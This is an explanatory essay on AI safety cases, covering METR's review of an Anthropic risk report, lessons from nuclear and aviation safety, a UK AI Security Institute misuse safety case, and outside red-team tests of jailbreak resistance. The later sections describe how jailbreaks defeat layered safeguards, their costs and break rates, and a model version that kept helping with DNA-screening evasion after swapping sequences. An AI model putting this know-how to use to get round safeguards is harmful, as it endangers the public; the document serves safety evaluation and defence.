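The finding on whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold made little difference to its release. A model over the threshold needs ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. But in its February Risk Report, Anthropic used the same finding to support a much bigger claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was "very low" because the model's capabilities were limited.

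METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It considered the small sample a minor weakness and the answer options a significant one. It recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards answering no. The survey had "ASL 4" in its title, and staff read at the start that their answers would be a main input to the decision on that level. The key question sat in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the follow-up conversations might also have put pressure on staff, since an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form. It had no reason to think this pressure was strong, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

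METR was more worried about calibration. A person is well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. METR had run randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and the experience made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work. It especially doubted that they could judge how much more a model they had hardly used might do with better tools. Anthropic made its sample more representative by including people other than its heaviest users, but this made the problem worse. Checking the forecasts would partly help. They were for three months ahead, so by May Anthropic could have begun comparing them with what its engineers had built.

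Two of METR's objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. METR marked itself "uncertain" on whether falling short of full automation was enough to make the risk low. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in every field, including weapons, without arguing for it. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted to see evidence.

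METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its own testing of the model persuaded it, together with months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. Anthropic also privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

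Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but much of the evidence for that arrived after the release. The absence of reports is also weaker evidence about this risk than it might be about others, because a company that had automated much of its own research could have commercial reasons to keep quiet. METR's review was limited by Anthropic's right to veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants to restrict such rights to redactions in future.

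### Lower confidence and a new test in August 2026

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, 2026. A security blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the new rating for automated research as "low" and calls it unchanged, although the February rating was "very low". The report also covered an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

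Anthropic had, however, built a harder test called CoBench. It gives a model problems that came up inside Anthropic and that staff have since solved, and measures how often the model finds the root cause. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 found 62.8% of the causes, against 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that a model able to fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

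Models can still fail CoBench, so Anthropic can use it to make a new inability argument. Diagnosing faults is only part of research, so a high score wouldn't prove that a model could replace a researcher, but a model that often fails to diagnose them probably couldn't. Model 2's score also understates how many of Anthropic's past problems it could diagnose, because Anthropic had left out those that Mythos Preview solved reliably. The margin below the 85% threshold is not very wide. Model 2 beat the best earlier score by 8 points, and fewer than three more gains of that size would take a model to the threshold. That threshold, like the earlier one of 0.6, is a matter of judgement, so the new test reduces Anthropic's reliance on expert opinion but doesn't end it.

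The standard had changed too. In February Anthropic had asked staff whether the model could replace one entry-level researcher. By August it was asking whether a model could replace its whole research and engineering staff, and its policy set the threshold at the point where AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thought AI was speeding up its work, but not yet by that much. The new threshold addresses METR's objection that research could accelerate dangerously before anyone fully automates it. Yet thezvi reports that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say models might be able to replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic had reported that no one answered yes to a similar question in February.

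Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2. Keeping it internal protects it from outside attackers but does little to limit the risk from automated research, because Anthropic's staff already use it heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data.

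## Nuclear, chemical and aircraft safety: arguing from barriers when the hazard is certain

The operator of a nuclear power station can't make an inability argument, because the fuel in a working reactor could plainly harm people far outside the site. The operator argues instead that the barriers between the fuel and the public are numerous and reliable enough. Chemical companies and air forces argue similarly. An AI developer that can no longer rule out a dangerous capability is in a similar position, and these older industries have decades of experience with how such arguments succeed and fail.

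In Britain, nobody may run a nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the licence requires an adequate safety case. Inspectors assess the case using ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014). In July 2026, ONR put a shorter replacement with the same title out for consultation.

### Defence in depth

ONR most prefers designs that remove the hazard, such as a vessel in which nuclear material cannot start a chain reaction. This is the closest nuclear engineering comes to an inability argument. A power reactor can't work without a chain reaction, so ONR expects defence in depth, a series of barriers that are as independent of one another as practicable. If one barrier fails, the next should compensate for the failure or correct it.

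| Level | Purpose | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, good construction and maintenance |
| 2 | Notice abnormal operation and correct it | Instruments, alarms and control systems |
| 3 | Stop a foreseen fault from becoming an accident | Engineered safety systems |
| 4 | Control a severe accident beyond what the design allowed for | Extra equipment and accident procedures |
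| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material | Emergency response on and off the site |

The early levels matter most. In the 2014 edition, ONR tells inspectors not to treat measures that limit a severe accident as a substitute for preventing one. It also ranks safety measures by how little they depend on anything working correctly at the time. Passive measures, which need no control system or operator, come first, followed by automatic systems, systems that an operator has to switch on, and finally rules and procedures. By this standard, an AI developer acts early when it leaves dangerous material out of its training data, and very late when it bans a user who has already received a dangerous answer.

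### How much risk is tolerable

Barriers reduce a risk without removing it, so the operator also has to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The British system divides risks into three regions. For a member of the public, ONR treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Risks between these levels are tolerable, meaning that people will live with them in return for some benefit if they are confident that someone is controlling them. A separate, stricter scale covers accidents at a site that would eventually kill 100 or more people, with an upper level of 1 in 100,000 per year and a lower level of 1 in 10 million.

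The law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, even when they already meet the upper level. An operator must adopt a further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives no formula for "grossly", but starts from evidence given to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. With that factor, if a new filter would prevent £1 million of expected harm, the operator could hardly reject it as too expensive unless it cost more than about £10 million.

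Most nuclear activities in Britain fall in the tolerable region, so inspectors spend much of their effort judging whether the operator could reasonably do more. They start from what good operators already do. An AI developer that accepted this test would have to explain why it had not added another safeguard, even when its model had every protection its own policy required.

ONR is now changing its levels, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons. In its consultation document (ONR, 2026), it renames the numerical targets "risk indicators" and tells inspectors not to seek further improvements once a risk is below the lower level. It also relaxes several of the lower levels for radiation doses. The level for a person living off the site rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts per year. Critics may well dislike these changes, but they can see what they are because ONR printed the old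 and new values side by side, gave reasons for the changes and asked for comments before adopting them. ONR expects to update the framework again after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

### Multiplying the barriers

Chemical engineers often calculate the remaining risk with a layer-of-protection analysis. They choose an event that could start an accident and estimate how often it happens. Then they multiply that frequency by each barrier's probability of failing when needed, and compare the result with the frequency the company has decided to tolerate.

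Consider a petrol tank that could overflow while someone is filling it. The numbers here are invented, but not unusual for this kind of analysis:

| Step | Assumed value | Frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The level gauge sticks during filling | Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 |
| An operator fails to act on a separate high-level alarm | 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| An automatic shut-off fails | 1 time in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
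| The spilled petrol ignites and kills someone | 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the company tolerates such a death only once in 100,000 years, the plant is ten times too dangerous. It could fix this by adding a second automatic shut-off that also fails one time in ten. The method is useful in large part because it shows how reliable the missing barrier has to be.

Engineers can count a barrier only if it would still work after the starting event and after the other barriers had failed. An alarm wired to the stuck gauge would not sound, so they could not count it. The alarm in the table counts because it has its own sensor.

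Even barriers with separate equipment can fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. If the two shut-offs were independent, they would fail together 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But the same technician may have set both of them wrongly, or both may contain the same faulty part. The beta-factor model allows for this by assuming that a fixed share of each barrier's failures, written β, comes from causes that disable both at once. If β is one fifth, each shut-off's 10% failure rate consists of 2% from shared causes and 8% from its own. The chance that both fail is then about

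0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or 2.6%.

The tank would therefore cause about 2.6 deaths in 100,000 years, and the plant would miss its target again. The error gets worse as engineers add more barriers or better ones:

| Barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each failing 1 time in 10 | 1% | 2.6% |
| Three, each failing 1 time in 10 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
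| Two, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

A third barrier of the same kind adds little protection, because the shared causes behind the 2% would disable it too. For the very reliable pair in the last row, assuming independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of 200.

For this reason, the 2014 principles limit the reliability that operators may claim. However many duplicate parts a safety system has, ONR generally won't accept a claim that common causes disable it less than once in 100,000 demands. For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. ONR describes the first figure as a judgement about the best that current data could support for a simple system. The 2026 draft of this principle gives no figure but keeps the reasoning that reliability is limited by the possibility of a common cause rather than by the number of duplicates. The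 remedy is to use barriers with different working principles, manufacturers and design teams, and to keep them physically apart.

Few AI safeguards would score well on that list. One company usually builds all the layers around its model, often with similar training data and methods, so a request worded in an unexpected way may get past several of them. Outside testers have begun to measure how often this happens. Until a developer has such measurements, it shouldn't multiply the failure rates of its safeguards.

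### Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The aircraft had a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence had accepted the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the loss and published the findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems drew up the safety case with a ministry team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to a short extract from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, also titled *The Nimrod Review*. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that preparing the safety case took nearly four years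 and cost more than £400,000.

Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But a clean record puts only a loose limit on the chance of a rare disaster, and the Nimrod's record wasn't really clean. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and the air force had come to accept leaks as normal. By 2006 the aircraft were also old and flying more missions, so their early years were a poor guide to the risk.

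*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how little the safety case had to do with running the aircraft. None of the engineers and crew at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write it, and very few knew that it existed. The contractors had failed to close off or properly mitigate 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, but officials signed off the safety case as complete during a PowerPoint session. The inquiry concluded that proper skill and care would have uncovered the fire risk and prevented the loss (reproduced in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

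Many of the inquiry's criticisms apply to military safety cases in general. Consultants wrote long documents in obscure language, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They described old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked that the paperwork had followed the right process without checking whether it was true. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and thought it worse than useless because it gave people a false sense of security.

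The criticism most relevant to AI concerns how people build the argument. A safety case usually begins with the claim that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave warned that this can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who start from the conclusion tend to look for support and stop once they find it. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, suggested arguing instead that "the risks are controlled", and saying openly where they are not yet controlled well enough. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues also begins with a claim of safety, but its list of defeaters partly remedies this by making the developer write down what would prove the argument wrong.

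Haddon-Cave wanted the services to write their own cases and to call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Writing cases in-house makes sense for an air force, whose crews know the aircraft best and may die if the case is wrong. It offers less protection in AI, where companies already write their own cases. Their staff know the models well, but the companies profit from the release and most of the possible victims are outsiders. The Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected the idea of "risk cases", according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

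Safety cases seem to drift into paperwork even when everyone knows about the danger. In 2001, eight years before the Nimrod review, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash made several of the same complaints. After a government taskforce called for a fundamental reset, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced new guidance to return nuclear safety cases to their original purpose, as practical documents that operators use. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly. But if regulated industries with decades of practice keep having this problem, AI companies should expect it too.

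### Barriers against people who adapt

The arithmetic for the petrol tank depends on knowing how often each part fails. Engineers can estimate this for a common type of valve because companies have installed, tested and repaired thousands of them over decades, and a new one behaves much like the old ones. AI safeguards have no such history. A developer may change its classifiers and the model within months, and a failure rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

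Nuclear engineers have a similar difficulty with software, which doesn't wear out but may contain mistakes that affect every copy. For safety systems that rely on it, ONR looks for a disciplined development process and an independent assessment of both the process and the result. If these measures can't demonstrate enough reliability, the operator can add a second system built with a different technology. AI developers could adopt this approach more easily than the valve statistics.

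A bigger difference is that AI safeguards, unlike a valve, face people trying to defeat them. In a layer-of-protection analysis, the frequency of the starting event depends on the equipment, but a person who wants a dangerous answer from an AI model decides how often to ask. If a set of safeguards fails on 1% of attempts, each independent of the last, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With the 2.6% failure rate from the beta-factor example, the chance is 93%. Real attackers do better than this, because they learn from each refusal and can share a method that works. Monitoring is valuable partly because it limits how many attempts an attacker gets. A developer that notices the attempts and bans the user after ten would reduce the 63% figure to about 10%, provided the user can't simply open another account.

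ONR doesn't apply its numerical risk framework to deliberate attacks either. In its 2024 guidance, ONR explains that an "intelligent adversary" acts in a planned way that is "not amenable to numerical risk estimation". For security, it makes qualitative judgements based on the state's assessment of current threats, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, the materials involved and the harm an attack could do. The nuclear industry's accident figures are therefore the wrong precedent for an AI developer's argument about misuse.

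The physical protection of nuclear sites is a closer match. It starts from a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their number, weapons and skills and whether they have help from an insider. In force-on-force exercises, a trained team plays the attackers and tries to reach vital equipment while the guards try to stop them. The US Energy Policy Act of 2005 required regulators to hold these exercises at nuclear power plants at least once every three years.

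AI companies already do something similar when they specify an attacker and pay red teams, testers who try to get past a system's defences. The non-expert attacker in the cyber template is a modest design-basis threat. Nuclear practice is stricter because governments set the threat, using secret intelligence, and take responsibility for attackers too strong for the site's guards. An AI developer usually chooses its own threat, so it can make its safeguards look sufficient by assuming a weak attacker. Nobody has clearly taken responsibility for stronger attackers.

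The exercises can reveal weaknesses but can't show that there are none, because a win for the guards means only that one team failed with one plan. Barnett and Thiergart made the same point about models that fail capability tests. The problem is worse for AI because someone attacking a chatbot can practise on the real target from home, whereas an attack on a power station is dangerous, hard to rehearse and likely to be the attackers' only chance. A three-year cycle of exercises would be far too slow for a system that people can probe every day.

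### The safety engineers' criticism and a pessimistic reply

Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, three researchers at York, including the safety engineer Ibrahim Habli, object that most AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. A developer trains a model, looks for dangerous behaviour and calls the model safe if it finds none. The researchers point out that aviation engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. They want AI safety cases to begin before training, with choices such as which data to leave out, and to continue until the developer retires the model. They also warn that a document written at the end to confirm that a model is safe could amount to safety only on paper.

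This criticism is largely fair to inability arguments, which rest almost entirely on tests of a finished model. The comparison with aviation is less fair, because an aircraft designer can calculate in advance how a wing will behave, while early decisions about an AI model can lower the risk without giving the developer much evidence of how low it is. The York researchers accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for AI, and they recommend careful qualitative reasoning as well.

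Their use of ALARP is less convincing. They note that if a release carried even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because a developer may stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is effectively infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, so the developer could never stop. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by giving each kind of accident a finite severity and an upper limit on its frequency. AI developers would need comparable limits before ALARP could be of much use for catastrophic risks.

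Others working on AI safety doubt that companies will produce strong safety cases while progress is this fast. High assurance for very capable models would mean protecting them from the best-resourced state hackers and showing that they are not secretly working against their developers, and both may take longer than the companies are likely to allow. The petrol-tank arithmetic shows roughly how demanding nuclear standards would be for misuse alone. Suppose that without safeguards there was a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of someone using a model to kill at least 100 people. Getting down to ONR's upper level for accidents of that size would take a 1,000-fold reduction. Three independent safeguards that each failed one time in ten would just achieve it. If a fifth of each safeguard's failures were shared by all three, they would reduce the risk only about 50-fold, leaving it some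 20 times too high.

A nuclear operator in that position might have to shut down, because ONR can intervene when a site exceeds the upper level. An AI company without such a regulator decides for itself whether to stop, and the pessimists expect it to continue, since a pause of several years would let less careful rivals overtake it. The pessimists would rather researchers looked for clear evidence of danger, which might persuade a government to act, than built tests that matter only if the result is reassuring. The York researchers discuss a similar objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. The Nimrod contractors had nearly four years to collect such evidence, but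 they left the fatal risk unresolved in a document that the ministry accepted.

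## The UK AI Security Institute's model safety case and outside tests of safeguards

A developer whose model could help with a serious attack can still argue that its safeguards make misuse take so much time and effort that few attackers would see it through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest published version of this argument. Three of its six authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). Clymer also led the 2024 paper that sorted safety arguments into four kinds. In the example, an imaginary developer has already found through testing that its model can meaningfully help attackers, so it can't make an inability argument.

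The example safety case follows five steps that the AI Security Institute had recommended a few months earlier in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then lists the safeguards. It gathers evidence that they work, using third parties to collect or check it. It plans regular retests, then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The steps don't include a pass mark. When the Institute introduced the example in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it described a gap in knowing what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

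### From red-team hours to expected harm

The attacker in the example has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The developer trains its model to refuse, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards, and updates its models every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has found.

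Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and the developer hides the set from the staff who build the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the model's answer would be without safeguards). The result is a curve for each red-teamer, showing requests fulfilled against time spent.

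Red-teamers who kept getting banned would have less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them but leaves their accounts open. For each of these bans, it adds a time penalty based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks.

The developer tries to overestimate the attackers. It hires red-teamers who are better at this work than novices, pays them for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The red-teamers can attempt the requests in any order and use anything a novice could find or buy.

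To turn hours into harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. The expected harm per year in any situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* is the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who works for time *t*. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The uplift is the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm with no assistant:

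U = R(safeguarded) − R(none)

(The paper's formula for R(none) contains the success curve for the assistant without safeguards, evidently a misprint.) The developer works out the success curve for the safeguarded assistant from the curve for the unsafeguarded one:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice makes *Q* requests per day, so *r* requests take *r/Q* days. *E(r)* is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. In the equation, attackers make the same progress as before but reach each point later, and some will have given up by then. The developer releases the model only if the uplift is below its limit.

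Most of the inputs are not measurements:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers will keep going | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
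| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team measurements, extended and adjusted |

Even the last row involves some guesswork. The developer has to extrapolate the red-teamers' curves, and experts have to allow for illegal ways of getting a new account that the red team can't try.

### Which assumption matters most

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the guesses. Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt, and after the first two weeks, half of those remaining give up every eight weeks. Anyone who finishes the work has a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people. The safeguards add 24 weeks to the work.

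| Situation | Weeks of work needed | Share of attackers who last that long | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 66 | 1 in 256 | 0.4 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 18 | 1 in 4 | 25 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 42 | 1 in 32 | 3.1 |

The uplift is about 2.7 expected deaths per year. If the developer had set its limit at 5, it could release the model. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

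| Input changed | Uplift if halved | Uplift if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (10) | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Delay from safeguards (24 weeks) | 8.4 | 0 |
| Time for half the remaining attackers to give up (8 weeks) | 0.1 | 11.4 |

The attackers' persistence matters most. Doubling it multiplies the uplift by about four, while doubling the number of attempts or the damage only doubles the uplift. The exact figures assume that attackers give up at a constant rate, but persistence will usually matter a great deal because the whole argument relies on delay making people give up. Red teams can't measure this persistence, since red-teamers are doing a paid job and the attackers are would-be mass murderers. Doubling the size of a red team could therefore leave a developer no better able to tell whether its model was under the limit.

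If the safeguards in this example added more than 48 weeks of delay, the formula would give a negative uplift, which would mean that releasing the assistant saved lives by wasting attackers' time. The negative result comes from assuming that novices keep making the same requests however long the answers take. Real attackers would presumably go back to books and search engines, so a cautious developer should treat a negative result as zero.

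Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative. That looks difficult for at least two of them. First, the model uses the same number of attempts whether or not the assistant exists, although a capable assistant might lead more people to try. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which describes a similar model for nine kinds of cyberattack, separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes, partly to allow for these extra attackers. Second, the safety case treats attempts as independent, but attackers can share a working jailbreak.

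### Monitoring after release

Once the model is public, far more people look for jailbreaks, and some publish what they find. The developer therefore keeps its red team working and lets the team search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a novice could. The developer also continuously updates its estimate of the risk. If the estimate is on course to reach the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

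To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across most questions in a dangerous field. In their illustrative run, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still had work to do. Attackers who had already started would finish sooner. In the invented example above, someone halfway through the 42 weeks of work would need nine more weeks if the safeguards failed, instead of 21.

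The one-month period is arbitrary, and the three months came from example settings. With those figures, a developer that needs a month to respond has two months to notice the jailbreak. The simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try an attack, which seems optimistic. Clymer and colleagues concede that the developer probably couldn't respond in time to attacks that take only a few days or a few requests. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The model may be most useful for showing a developer which of its beliefs the release depends on, since the final number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

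The safety case also requires the safeguards to stay in place. As evidence, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But the developer can weaken them itself, for instance because they block too many harmless questions. For *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, repeatedly ran the same 542 biology prompts on models already in use. From early October to early November 2026, the share of hazardous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. In earlier tests, the share that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused had risen from 46% to 74%. SecureBio traced both changes mainly to blocks outside the model itself.

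Some of the prompts that SecureBio counts as hazardous are about research it thinks verified scientists should be able to discuss, so the fall for Grok 4.7 may not have exposed the most dangerous material. A developer can also loosen safeguards with little apparent loss of safety. In one week, the share of harmless and borderline questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, and it still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. In either case, a safety case that relied on tests from release day would soon be out of date.

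### How long safeguards hold against experts

The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

That is real progress, but several hours is a very small delay in an attempt that takes months. In the invented example, safeguards that added a week would reduce the uplift only from 24.6 expected deaths to 22.5. A developer with safeguards of that strength would have to show that novices need far longer than the Institute's experts, or that it would discover and block the jailbreak before anyone had used it for long. It is plausible that a novice working alone would need far longer, but that does not help once an expert has published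 the method.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged that safeguards also differ greatly between companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimated how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and only $24 in the field where Grok was weakest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

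The $14,000 figure is a good result compared with $24, but it is less than half the budget of the novice in the example safety case, so it doesn't show that such a person couldn't afford a jailbreak. To support the safety case, FAR.AI would have had to keep going to $30,000 without success.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the counting of layers

Tests of a finished product can't show how many of its safeguards are working. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates this unusually clearly because OpenAI supplied versions of the same model with different safeguards switched on. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the public release on November 17.

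One benchmark tests whether an AI agent can get past companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, so nobody could argue that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI's two main protections against requests for this kind of help were refusal training and classifiers.

Refusal training alone was enough for earlier pre-release models to refuse every request in this benchmark with the classifiers off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested without classifiers refused only 2.1% of the requests. In some cases it replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio thought the substitution reduced the direct risk, but that the help could still be useful with a harmful sequence.

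SecureBio notified OpenAI on October 30. Before SecureBio finished its final report on November 13, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request from the start.

Tests of only the full product would therefore have shown 100% refusals both before and after the repair. The early version had two layers of protection, but for this task it relied almost entirely on the classifiers. If an attacker had got past them, refusal training would have let through 97.9% of the requests. A developer can count a layer as protection only after testing it with the others switched off. Even then, the developer can't simply multiply the layers' failure rates to estimate how often all of them would fail, because they may fail for the same reasons.

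The difference also matters for ordinary use, because under trusted access a developer gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards, which may mean turning the classifiers off. Refusal training might then be the only safeguard left to stop a dishonest user from getting a dangerous answer. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends that developers report on safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model. It adds that current tests focus on the model and largely neglect access controls and monitoring.

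*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) maps five current practices that developers list as safeguards: filtering the training data, further training of the finished model, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. The first four can each stop some misuse directly, but an evaluation prevents misuse only if someone acts on the result, as OpenAI did here.

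OpenAI's quick repair is encouraging, but a perfect score on the benchmark that revealed the fault is weak evidence that the fault is gone. OpenAI may have fixed the general problem, or mainly the kinds of request that SecureBio reported. This is why Clymer and colleagues hide their test requests from the people who build the safeguards. A second set of requests unknown to OpenAI would be a better check.

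Outsiders can do such work only if the developer gives them the special versions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

### What public break rates measure

Some outside tests need no special access. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests with cash prizes, publishes results for dozens of models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed these figures for three models released in November 2026:

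| Model | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% |

Each percentage is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The attempts come from people trying to defeat the safeguards, so the figures don't mean that the model answers 2.9% of ordinary dangerous questions. One success also doesn't amount to a universal jailbreak or a usable weapon.

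The example safety case depends on how long an attacker would take, which can't be calculated from a break rate without further assumptions. At a break rate of 2.9%, an attacker needs about 34 attempts on average to get one answer. If each attempt took ten minutes (an invented figure), one answer would take nearly six hours. The example safety case assumes that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. Getting three would take over 17 hours, which might well make people give up. But if the first success yielded a method that worked for every later question, the total delay would still be nearly six hours, and the safeguards would hardly matter. A developer can therefore learn more from finding out whether a jailbreak can be reused than from reducing the break rate from 3% to 2%.

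An average rate also hides large differences in skill. In one set of contest results on the tracker, covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded, averaging about 133 successes each. This supports the idea that safeguards stop most novices, at least those who work alone. It also means that a small red team without skilled attackers could badly overestimate a safeguard.

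### Inability claims about attackers

All this evidence shares a weakness with the capability tests it replaced. Developers who argue that attackers can't defeat the safeguards because red-teamers have failed to do so are still making an inability claim, but about people instead of the model.

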